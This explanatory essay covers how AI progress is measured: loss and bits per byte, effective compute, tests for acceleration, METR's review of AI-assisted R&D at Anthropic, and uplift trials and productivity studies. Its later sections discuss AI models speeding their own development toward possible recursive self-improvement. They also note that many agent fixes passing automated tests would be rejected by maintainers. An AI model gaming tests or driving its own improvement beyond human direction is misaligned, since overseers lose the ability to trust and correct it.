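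A more awkward problem for setting limits is that nobody knows the lowest loss possible. Some tokens are unpredictable even in principle, such as a programmer's arbitrary choice of name for a variable. The loss can't fall below this floor, and only the part above it can shrink. Two invented floors show how much depends on this:

| Assumed floor | Avoidable loss removed, GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 | Remaining avoidable loss removed by reaching 0.70 |
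|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 25% | 13% |
| 0.60 | 48% | 38% |

Going from 0.76 to 0.70 is a moderate step if the floor is low, but it removes more than a third of the remaining avoidable errors if the floor is high. Pachocki expects smaller falls in loss to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the floor. A limit of 0.70 could therefore be much looser or stricter than it looks, and developers would have to set it without knowing which.

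### Comparing different companies' models

A token isn't a standard unit. Each developer has its own tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, and longer tokens are harder to predict. Suppose two companies test their models on the same 1,200-byte file, where a byte is roughly one character of code. Company A's tokeniser produces 400 tokens, and its model has a loss of 0.80 per token. Company B's produces 300 tokens, and its model has a loss of 1.00 per token. Company A's model has the lower loss per token, but Company B's has the lower loss per byte, at 0.25 compared with 0.27.

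Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes instead of tokens removes the distortion:

$$\text{bits per byte}=\frac{L\times\text{tokens}}{\ln 2\times\text{bytes}}$$

Company A's model scores 0.38 bits per byte and company B's scores 0.36, so company B's model is the better predictor. The unit comes from data compression. A program could use a model's predictions to compress the file, and bits per byte is roughly the number of bits it would need to store each byte of the original.

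Microsoft could skip this step because it uses the same tokeniser as OpenAI. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 for MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's test set, with OpenAI's permission. He called the numbers directly comparable and said the model was roughly comparable to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. He regards this access as a special case and expects other companies to need bits per byte and different test sets.

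Bits per byte corrects only for differences between tokenisers. A company that trains on more code will predict code better, even if its model is no better at anything else. OpenAI's models may also have an advantage on OpenAI's code if their training data included other code written in the same house style, in which case 0.819 makes Microsoft's model look slightly worse than it is. If developers agreed on a shared limit, one of them could leave certain kinds of code out of its training data, stay above the agreed loss and still build a model that is very capable in, say, biology. Testing on several kinds of text would make this harder, but someone would have to run the tests and keep the test sets secret from every developer.

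TheZvi argues that companies should publish their figures now anyway, because the change in loss within each family of models matters most at first. This is sensible, but even one company's series can be misleading. He mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change of tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokeniser split OpenAI's code into 5% fewer tokens, a model that predicted the code as well as GPT-4 would have a loss of 0.96 instead of 0.91. The published series would then understate the progress made before 2026 and make the later bend look sharper than it was.

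TheZvi reports that Toby Ord also worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. TheZvi doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data. A small test set may matter less than it seems to, because every model predicts the same code. Contamination would be more serious, because it could lower the 2026 models' loss without any improvement in general ability. Testing the models on a second, newer set of code would reveal it.

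### Training compute and effective compute

Before OpenAI's disclosure, outsiders who wanted to compare base models mostly had to use training compute, which they can estimate from the hardware. Transformer cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 can perform up to 312 trillion operations per second. If the chips averaged a third of that speed for 95 days, the total was

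$$25{,}000\times\frac{3.12\times10^{14}}{3}\times 8.2\times10^{6}\text{ seconds}\approx 2\times10^{25}\text{ operations}$$

Limited hardware also helps explain why pretraining stalled for so long. By You's estimate, a run 100 times larger than GPT-4's would have needed about 800,000 of the newer H100 chips for months. OpenAI had around 500,000 chips in total at the start of 2025, and it also needed them to serve customers and run experiments.

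Raw compute misses improvements in method, such as better network designs, cleaner data and more efficient training procedures. Effective compute tries to include them. It is the amount of compute an older method would have needed to match the new model:

$$C_{\text{effective}}=C_{\text{actual}}\times G$$

Here $G$ is the gain in algorithmic efficiency. Suppose an old method reaches a loss of 0.90 with one unit of compute, and each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.05. A new model trained with 10 units reaches 0.80. The old method would have needed 100 units to reach that loss, so the new model's effective compute is 100 units and $G$ is 100/10 = 10.

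The fall in OpenAI's prediction loss in 2026 could come from much larger training runs, much better methods or both, and the loss alone doesn't show which. Pachocki attributes the fall mostly to long-term investment in research and compute, with a smaller contribution from automation. Outsiders would need to know how much compute was used for each point on the chart to check this.

### How fast do algorithms improve?

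One way to estimate $G$ is to measure how much compute different methods need to reach the same result. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) that matching AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, took 44 times less compute by 2019. The compute required had halved about every 16 months.

The other way is to fit an equation to the results of many published models. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues did this for language models published between 2012 and 2023. Their equation predicts each model's loss from its size, amount of training data and year of publication. The effect of the year, after allowing for the other two, is the estimate of algorithmic progress. They found that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months, with a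 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months.

That interval is wider than it looks, because the gains compound:

| Halving time | Gain per year | Gain over three years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 5.3-fold | 147-fold |
| 8 months | 2.8-fold | 23-fold |
| 14 months | 1.8-fold | 6-fold |

So two analysts who both accept the study could disagree by a factor of 25 about a model's effective compute after only three years.

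Researchers disagree more fundamentally about whether $G$ is a single number. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues started from an estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They tested the main innovations in small models and added others from the literature, but could explain a gain of less than 100-fold. Much of the rest came from the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Its advantage over its predecessor grows with compute, and when they included it, they could account for a gain of almost 7,000-fold.

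The same new method can therefore help a university a little and a company with a giant cluster a great deal. Effective compute also depends on which old method serves as the reference and on the scale of the comparison. Nobody has run the old method at anything close to the scale of frontier models, so estimates for those models extend the old curve far beyond the data. The unknown floor makes these estimates more uncertain because it affects how quickly the curve flattens.

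### Computation at the time of use

Loss and training compute describe a model before anyone uses it, so neither measures how much computation the model uses to answer each question. GPT-5's ranking, for example, depended heavily on its reasoning effort.

Even simple repetition can make a large difference. If a model solves a problem on 10% of its attempts, the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts succeeds is

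$$1-0.9^{20}=88\%$$

This helps only if someone can recognise the successful attempt, as with a mathematical proof that a computer can check or a software exploit that either works or doesn't. Pachocki reports the most striking new abilities in these same fields.

Effective compute can include some of these gains if researchers calibrate it on benchmark scores instead of loss. Epoch AI estimates that reasoning techniques cut the pretraining compute needed for a given performance to about a tenth, which would then count as $G=10$. But that figure holds only for a particular kind of task and a particular budget per question. Reasoning helps far more with a hard proof than with recalling a fact, so one model would have many values of effective compute.

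A limit on loss or training compute, including the compute thresholds in some laws, can't cap what a model can do after training. A developer that stopped pretraining at an agreed loss could still improve the model with more reinforcement learning and a better harness, and its customers could spend more on each question.

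## Testing whether capability gains are speeding up

OpenAI's loss curve bent sharply in 2026, and METR's doubling time is shorter for recent years than for the whole period since 2019. Both suggest that capabilities are improving faster than before. Showing that progress has sped up takes more data than showing that one model is better than another, because one or two unusual releases can make a steady trend appear to change pace.

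A careful test has four steps:

1. Choose the measure and its scale before looking at the results.
2. Fit a straight line to the scores of successive models, then fit a line whose slope can change at some date.
3. See which line better predicts later scores that played no part in the fit.
4. Repeat the test with other break dates and other sets of models.

The same data can look steady on one scale and accelerating on another. If a time horizon doubles every six months, from one hour to two, four and then eight, each gain in hours is twice the last, but the doubling time stays the same. Researchers usually count this as steady progress. Progress is then accelerating if the doubling time gets shorter or, on the ECI, if the number of points gained per year rises.

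The third step guards against fitting a break to noise. A line with a break always fits past scores at least as well as a straight line, because it can bend to match them.

### How one model can change the answer

Suppose a company releases a model every six months, and its first seven models score 100, 106, 111, 117, 122, 128 and 133 on an index. That is a steady 11 points a year. The eighth model, three and a half years after the first, scores 146, about seven points above the trend. The table shows the slopes of separate lines before and after three possible breaks, with the model released at the break included in both lines:

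| Break | Points per year before | After, with seven models | After, with eight models | Ratio with eight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 2 | 11.0 | 11.0 | 15.4 | 1.4 |
| Year 2.5 | 11.1 | 10.0 | 18.0 | 1.6 |
| Year 3 | 11.0 | – | 26.0 | 2.4 |

Acceleration appears only when the eighth model is included, and the speedup then ranges from a factor of 1.4 to 2.4. The largest speedup comes from the latest break, where the new line passes through only two models.

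The ninth model's score can test whether gains sped up. A straight line through the first eight scores predicts 148, while the line with a break at year 2 predicts 151.5. If the ninth model scores 144, the straight line was closer, and including the new score lowers the ratio for that break from 1.4 to 1.1. But many analyses include only models that set a new record, which would exclude this score because it is below the record of 146, even though it casts doubt on the acceleration.

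### Epoch AI's test

Ho and colleagues earlier suggested that a common capability scale could reveal a sudden acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes a broader test with four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another from WeirdML.

Epoch AI tried eight curves on each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. It fitted each curve to the early data, predicted scores for the next six months, then added one more data point and repeated the process. It also checked whether leaving out a single model changed which curve did best, and whether the results depended on counting only record-setting models or all main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

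Three of the four measures showed strong evidence that progress had sped up compared with a single straight line from 2023. Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, fit those three measures best overall. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as the others. But several other curves predicted individual measures almost as well, so Epoch AI couldn't determine the growth rate precisely.

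On WeirdML, a straight-line trend fit the data best. The benchmark gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, which is not what developers have been training for. But WeirdML had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a change in the trend.

The three positive results are not fully independent. The ECI and the mathematics index both include FrontierMath, and all three measures emphasize programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works best. Epoch AI warns that other kinds of work may not have sped up as much. It also notes that developers started using more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer within the same few months. The study is therefore good evidence that progress in programming and mathematics sped up around 2024, but it does not show which of these changes was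 responsible.

### A single jump on Anthropic's index

A newer question is whether progress sped up again from late 2025, this time because AI was helping to build AI. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic, whose version of the ECI, the AECI, uses internal benchmarks as well as public ones.

Claude Mythos Preview was the first sign of a change. Anthropic estimated the trend with breaks at several models. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that with the break at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. Anthropic placed the next model, Claude Opus 4.7, only about one point above the older trend, compared with 5.8 for Mythos Preview. Because Opus 4.7 came out later but scored lower than Mythos Preview, it did not affect Anthropic's ratio, and neither did the ninth model above.

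In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd pointed out that Mythos was a single data point. He thought it might reflect an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic couldn't sustain. This was reasonable at the time, and scores from Anthropic's next models were needed to settle whether he was right.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR got those scores before the public did. Its staff examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and included about fifteen interviews with Anthropic's staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but received free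 use of Anthropic's models. It saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and data on training compute, algorithmic efficiency and headcount, though Anthropic refused a few of its requests, according to The Indian Express.

METR estimated that Anthropic's AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR is more cautious overall. Most of the staff on the project think Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but they would not be surprised if the multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. The confidence interval doesn't include uncertainty about the choice of method, and the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR varied the method, according to Bot Mutiny.

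METR's estimate of the acceleration is higher than the 1.7 that Anthropic had reported in its system card for Claude Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models. These include three unreleased models, which METR's report calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Their training runs finished in July, August–September and September–October, respectively.

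The extra models matter more for the shape of the trend than for the move from 1.7 to 1.9. TheZvi observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that capabilities jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise improved at the same pace. Several further models well above the old line make that much harder to believe. For a fair comparison, though, analysts have to date all the models the same way. If they dated the old models by public release and the new ones by the end of training, recent progress would look faster than it was.

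### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic's compute may well have kept growing, but the old trend already reflected steady growth in compute, so compute could explain the faster pace only if its growth had sped up.

METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, 80% of the 0.9 increase is about 0.7, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. Other causes would add the remaining 0.2. METR calls the 80% estimate substantially uncertain and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

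This share is much harder to estimate than the growth rate. Even if compute is ruled out, new ideas, better data and staff changes remain possible causes, and nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have progressed without its own models. Pachocki, by contrast, says automation played only a minor role in OpenAI's 2026 fall in loss. Both accounts could be right, since they concern different companies and measures.

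People still direct the research at Anthropic, and staff told METR that AI speeds up the work mainly as an assistant. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes METR as saying that AI can't yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training. Researchers did describe "signs of life" in that direction.

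METR had thought a clear acceleration would be surprising, because research usually has diminishing returns and AI progress depends heavily on compute. TheZvi reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Because both had expected less, their change of mind is some evidence of acceleration, although what convinced METR is mostly secret.

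### Reasons to doubt the estimate

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR says the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal. Outsiders can best assess the growth in AECI scores, and they have far less evidence for checking the 80% attributed to AI.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, replied the same day that he had reached many of the same conclusions. He agreed that AI was making Anthropic's research faster but thought it was hard to tell by how much. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them because the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That is a serious argument for keeping the details from the public, but it doesn't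 explain why a government or a second evaluator shouldn't see them. McCandlish also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace in the coming weeks.

Anthropic's earlier reporting shows why outside access is useful. In its public August risk report, the company described AI's speed-up as significant but less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that a private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated from the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. "Less than two" was consistent with the central estimate, but "about two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models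 were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Another problem is the kind of task the AECI covers. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, by Chan and Huamani, describes METR's caveat that the acceleration may be limited to tasks that a program or a language model can grade. The models' weak results on METR's judgement tasks in November support this concern. But METR also saw signs that the AECI has sometimes understated the growth in real-world effects.

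The baseline may also be too low. A ratio of 1.9 can reflect fast recent progress or slow earlier progress, and METR lists reasons to think Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually low. If recent growth is 29 points a year, an earlier rate of 15 gives a ratio of 1.9, but an earlier rate of 20 gives only 1.45. If the models of late 2025, around the break, scored lower than they should have, the old line would be too flat and the new one too steep, and both errors would raise the ratio.

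When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR's two possible explanations are that Anthropic understated its earlier scores or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. If Anthropic understated its scores, the true acceleration is probably smaller than 1.9. A ratio of 1.4 would still be a substantial change, since a year would bring almost 17 months of progress at the earlier rate, but it is below the lower end of METR's confidence interval. For policy, a range of 1.3 to 3 is a better summary than 1.9.

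### Why a twelvefold boost to staff isn't twelvefold progress

Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures. In informal Slack polls, those who used the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considers these answers very weak evidence. Infobae notes that people put little effort into them, and that making one person more productive isn't the same as making the company faster.

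Even careful answers to such questions can be far off, because people have to imagine how long the work would have taken without AI. METR (2026) had already warned that programmers' estimates of their own speed-ups "can be quite unreliable". In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked people how much AI had increased the value of their work. The estimate for March 2026 was a factor of two, and METR's own staff gave the lowest figures of any group. METR suspects its staff had in mind its earlier findings that people overestimate the benefit. If knowing about the bias changed their answers, such surveys are a poor measure of productivity.

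Anthropic's surveys had other weaknesses. METR (2026) reviewed one from Anthropic's February risk report and recommended a larger sample, different framing and more detailed answer options. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. In March, Anthropic asked 130 employees about Mythos Preview, and their median estimate was a fourfold increase in output. Anthropic thought the real number was a bit lower, according to The Decoder.

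Suppose, though, that AI really does make some of a researcher's tasks 12 times faster. If those tasks used to take up a share $f$ of the working day, and AI makes them $s$ times faster, the overall speed-up is

$$\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/s}$$

With $f$ at 50% and $s$ at 12, the researcher works only 1.8 times as fast. Even with $f$ at 80%, the speed-up is less than fourfold, because the remaining 20% of the work now takes up most of the researcher's time.

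The same limit makes code output hard to interpret. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's developers produced about eight times as much code as they had before coding agents. Thomas Kwa of METR, giving his own opinion, points out that faster coding can raise code output only so far if other work is a strict bottleneck. If half the work was not coding, and each line still needed as much of that other work as before, even instant coding could only double output. An eightfold rise therefore suggests that developers now write a lot of code they previously wouldn't have bothered with, and that code is probably worth less per line. Anthropic says the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

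A company's progress also depends on things that AI assistants don't speed up much. Training runs take time, and researchers share a limited supply of chips for experiments. A simple model treats the pace of progress as

$$\text{pace}\propto L^{a}\,C^{1-a}$$

where $L$ is the effective amount of research labour, $C$ is the compute available for research, and $a$ is how much labour matters. If compute stays the same and $a$ is 0.5, 12 times as much labour makes progress about 3.5 times as fast. If $a$ is 0.28, it makes progress only twice as fast. The twelvefold boost and METR's doubling could therefore both be true, but nobody could work out the doubling from the poll without a good estimate of $a$.

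### A faster pace or a compounding one

Even if the factor of two is correct, Anthropic may have moved to a new steady pace, or it may keep accelerating. The second possibility is what worries people about recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI helps build the next one faster. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It isn't confident about this, because its view changed several times during the assessment, and Anthropic redacted the detailed analysis.

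Measured progress got faster over a period when people used AI heavily as an assistant. TheZvi writes that a naive extrapolation puts fully automated self-improvement less than a year away, but the measured trend does not show that AI can do the research alone.

Telling the two possibilities apart would take time. Suppose the old pace was 15 points a year and the new one is 30. After another year at a steady pace, the index would be 30 points higher. If the pace doubled over that year, the index would rise by about 43 points, and the difference would be easy to see. But after only three months, the gains would be 7.5 and 8.2 points, a difference smaller than the uncertainty in a typical model's score.

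## Measuring what a new model changes in real work

A model can score higher than its predecessor without helping anyone get more done, partly because of how benchmarks grade work. METR's *Notes* describes a check on SWE-bench Verified in which maintainers of the software projects reviewed recent AI agents' fixes. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed the automatic tests. If that held for a model scoring 80%, only about 40% of its fixes would be usable without further work.

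Checking the work also takes time. Suppose an expert needs $H$ hours for a task and $r$ hours to check a model's attempt, and a share $p$ of the attempts are good enough. An expert who checks every attempt and redoes the bad ones from scratch spends, on average,

$$r+(1-p)H$$

The model saves time only if its success rate, $p$, exceeds $r/H$, the time needed to check its work divided by the time the expert would take to do the task alone. For a five-hour task that takes one hour to check, the break-even success rate is 20%. On average, a model that succeeds 10% of the time adds half an hour per task, and one that succeeds 60% of the time saves two hours. A successor whose work is quicker to check can save time even if it scores no higher.

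Researchers have three main ways to measure such effects directly: randomised trials, blind comparisons with professionals' work, and records of what people produced before and after they started using AI.

### Trials with and without AI

A randomised trial measures uplift, the difference between what people achieve with a model and what they achieve without it. Researchers randomly assign which people get the model, or which tasks they can use it for, so the two groups should otherwise be alike on average.

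METR ran a trial with experienced open-source developers from February to June 2025. The developers listed tasks on their own projects in advance, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but Bowley points out in *METR's developer productivity research* that the developers thought AI had sped them up.

In August 2025, METR started a second trial with newer tools, more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial:

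| Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Tasks took 1.19 times as long with AI as without it in METR's first trial, and 0.82 times as long for the returning group, a fall of about 31%. But METR considers the new data an unreliable guide to the size of the change, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk having to do without AI. One developer held back tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

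Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand. AI saves 10% of the time on five of them and 60% on the other five, so the average saving is 35%. If the developer withholds four of the 60% tasks from a trial, the trial will find an average saving of only about 18%.

METR also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made refusals more common. Some developers left tasks unfinished when they had to work without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others ran an agent on one task while working on another, so they couldn't say how long either had taken. Bowley warns against posts that present the result as an 18% productivity boost. Both new intervals include zero, but the estimates aren't good evidence that AI had no effect either, because the selection problem probably makes them too low.

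METR's possible remedies all have drawbacks. Shorter, better-paid experiments might persuade more people to accept the rules. Fixed tasks would stop developers from choosing what to submit, but would be less like their normal work. Assigning each developer to work entirely with or without AI would also reduce this selection, but even more people might refuse.

A simpler way to measure a successor model is to randomly assign tasks to either the new model or the old one. Nobody would have to work without AI, and the result would be the gain between generations. It wouldn't show how much either model helps compared with no AI, and developers might still avoid submitting tasks that only the new model does well.

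### The novice laboratory trial

Researchers can keep a comparison group from using AI if they control the building and the computers. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) did this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. They gave everyone internet access, but blocked AI models for a randomly chosen 76 and gave the other 77 the leading models of mid-2025. Everyone worked alone on a series of laboratory tasks for eight weeks. The models ran without the safety classifiers that might have blocked some answers.

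The main outcome, chosen in advance, was completing the core sequence of tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so, and the difference was not significant. But so few people finished that the trial could detect only a very large effect. With five successes in the internet group, about 13 people in the AI group would have had to finish, 2.6 times the internet group's rate, for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level.

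Other results suggest a modest benefit. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks and tended to get further through the steps. In an analysis they hadn't planned in advance, Hong and colleagues combined the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% credible interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI making success anywhere from somewhat less likely to much more likely.

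The trial also shows why a model that scores well on biology benchmarks may not help a beginner. Participants had trouble getting accurate answers from the models, which often made mistakes on one of the harder tasks. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, the people with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

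Repeating the trial for a newer model requires new participants, because the original ones are no longer novices. The best design would be a single trial with three groups, one using the old model, one using the new model and one with internet access alone. If researchers run a separate trial for each model, the gain from one model to the next is a difference between two uplifts, and it includes the random error of four groups. In a combined trial, they can compare the two AI groups directly. With groups of the same size and similar variation in results, this halves the variance of the estimated gain.

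### Blind comparison with professional work

In a blind comparison, judges assess whether a model's finished work is as good as a professional's without knowing who or what produced either piece. OpenAI's GDPval does this for 44 occupations in nine large industries, with tasks that produce work such as documents, slides and spreadsheets. CoinGeek's *Frontier AI models rival industry experts' work quality* reports that in the September 2025 launch results, Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 47% of its comparisons with professionals, and GPT-5 won or tied 38.8%. GPT-4o, released about 15 months before GPT-5, won or tied 13.7%, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*. The odds of a win or tie rose about fourfold from GPT-4o to GPT-5.

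A model can score 50% on this measure and still lose to the professionals more often than it beats them. For example, it could win 30% of the time, tie 20% and lose 50%.

OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra has no GDPval score. For newer models, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* uses the 220 public tasks and turns blind comparisons between models into Elo ratings. These ratings rank models against each other, so they don't measure whether a model has caught up with professionals. Artificial Analysis reported that Claude Opus 4.8 led with 1890 in early June 2026. Claude Fable 5 was later rated 1932. If both ratings are on the same scale, Fable 5 would win about 56% of its comparisons with Opus 4.8. Claude Opus 5.5 leads the newer version of the test.

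The Remote Labor Index (RLI) is a harder test. Its 240 projects come from real freelance work in fields such as architecture, video animation and data analysis. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* puts them at more than 6,000 hours of professional work worth over $140,000, or about 25 hours and $600 per project. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* defines the main score, the automation rate, as the share of projects on which human evaluators find the AI's work at least as good as the professional's.

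The first three rows below are launch scores from United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype*, and the rest come from The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*:

| System | Automation rate | Approximate number of projects |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.7% | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.1% | 5 |
| Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
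| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% | 39 |

The launch scores are too close to zero to rank the systems, since each differs from the next by one project. Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 is clearer, at 7.8 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 5.8 points if we treat the two scores as independent. The top score rose from 2.5% to 16.1% between October 2025 and July 2026, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 464*.

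Some of that rise may not come from the models. The Center for AI Safety said in its announcement, reproduced in Human Progress' *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, that the three newest models had "stronger agent scaffolding", meaning a better harness. Rerunning GPT-5 with the new harness would show how much the harness contributed.

GPT-5 matched or beat professionals on 38.8% of GDPval's tasks but only 1.7% of the RLI's projects. Both tests use paid professionals' work as the standard, so the choice of tasks can affect the score more than several model releases do. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on both tests to go along with real usefulness. But they note that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so a high score on either test wouldn't mean that AI could do a whole job. The main bias of blind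 comparisons is that somebody has already worked out what the client wants and written it down, which makes models look more useful than they are.

The great advantage of comparing models' work with professionals' work is that the comparison is easy to repeat. The professionals' work already exists, so a new model only has to produce its own version. The judges' standards may have changed since the last round, so they should see the old and new models' work mixed together.

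### Before and after at one company

Unlike tests, records from firms can show how much output changed once people started using AI, and they cover the parts of a job that tests leave out. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief set a target in June 2025 of doubling output within a year. The company measured output in merged pull requests. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for review before it is added to the main code.

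The average developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Some of that increase might have happened anyway, so He and colleagues used a method called difference-in-differences. In its simplest form, it divides the growth among people who adopted AI by the growth among people whose AI use didn't change:

$$\text{effect}=\frac{\text{adopters after}\,/\,\text{adopters before}}{\text{others after}\,/\,\text{others before}}$$

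If adopters go from 20 pull requests to 30 while the others go from 10 to 12, the effect is 1.5/1.2, or 1.25. At the real company, the preferred estimate was 1.46 at the level of AI use reached by April 2026. The gain began with a jump of about 12%, but most of it built up as AI use increased.

Developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, which is the main source of bias. Productive people may use it more because they have more work to do. Estimates of the average effect of adoption range from 14% to 42% depending on the method, and one of the lower estimates was not statistically significant. A public target also gives people a reason to split their work into smaller pieces, but the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so that doesn't seem to explain the rise.

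Reviewing the extra code became the bottleneck. The company's total pull requests roughly tripled, while the number of reviewers grew by half. The share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review took over much of the rest. Pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging.

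He and colleagues found no increase in the number of review rounds, whereas *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code needed 11.8% more rounds. The form of the extra work may therefore vary from place to place. The share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise, but that measure would miss slower damage, such as code that is harder to maintain.

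### From code to finished software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the gains all the way to finished products, using data on more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. They matched each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier, because a current developer who seemed not to use AI might be using it privately. The table shows the increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, for early tools that complete code as the developer types and for agents that write and edit code alongside the developer:

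| Output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% |

When agents that work on their own are included, the combined increase was 180% for commits, 50% for projects and 30% for releases. The number of new apps also rose overall in four app marketplaces, but total use of new apps did not increase.

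Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by how poorly AI-written code substitutes for the human work that follows it. Their estimate of the elasticity of substitution is 0.25, where zero would mean that the two are useful only in fixed proportions. For one stage of production, if AI multiplies the supply of code by $x$, human effort stays the same, and code initially accounts for a share $s$ of the cost, output grows by a factor of

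$$\left(s\,x^{-3}+1-s\right)^{-1/3}$$

If $s$ is 50%, 2.8 times as much code raises output by only 24%, and unlimited code would raise it by 26%. At that point, a successor that only writes more code adds almost nothing. To raise output much further, it has to help with reviewing, testing or releasing the software.

People often adopt a new tool just as they start a busy period, which can exaggerate its effect. Demirer and colleagues checked for this by looking at developers who adopted Docker, a non-AI tool for packaging software. Their commits were still up 23% after the same period, so this bias might explain some of the 109% increase for interactive agents, but probably not most of it. The result for releases is less certain. Claude Code users released 29% more, while the estimates for GitHub's and OpenAI's interactive tools were close to zero.

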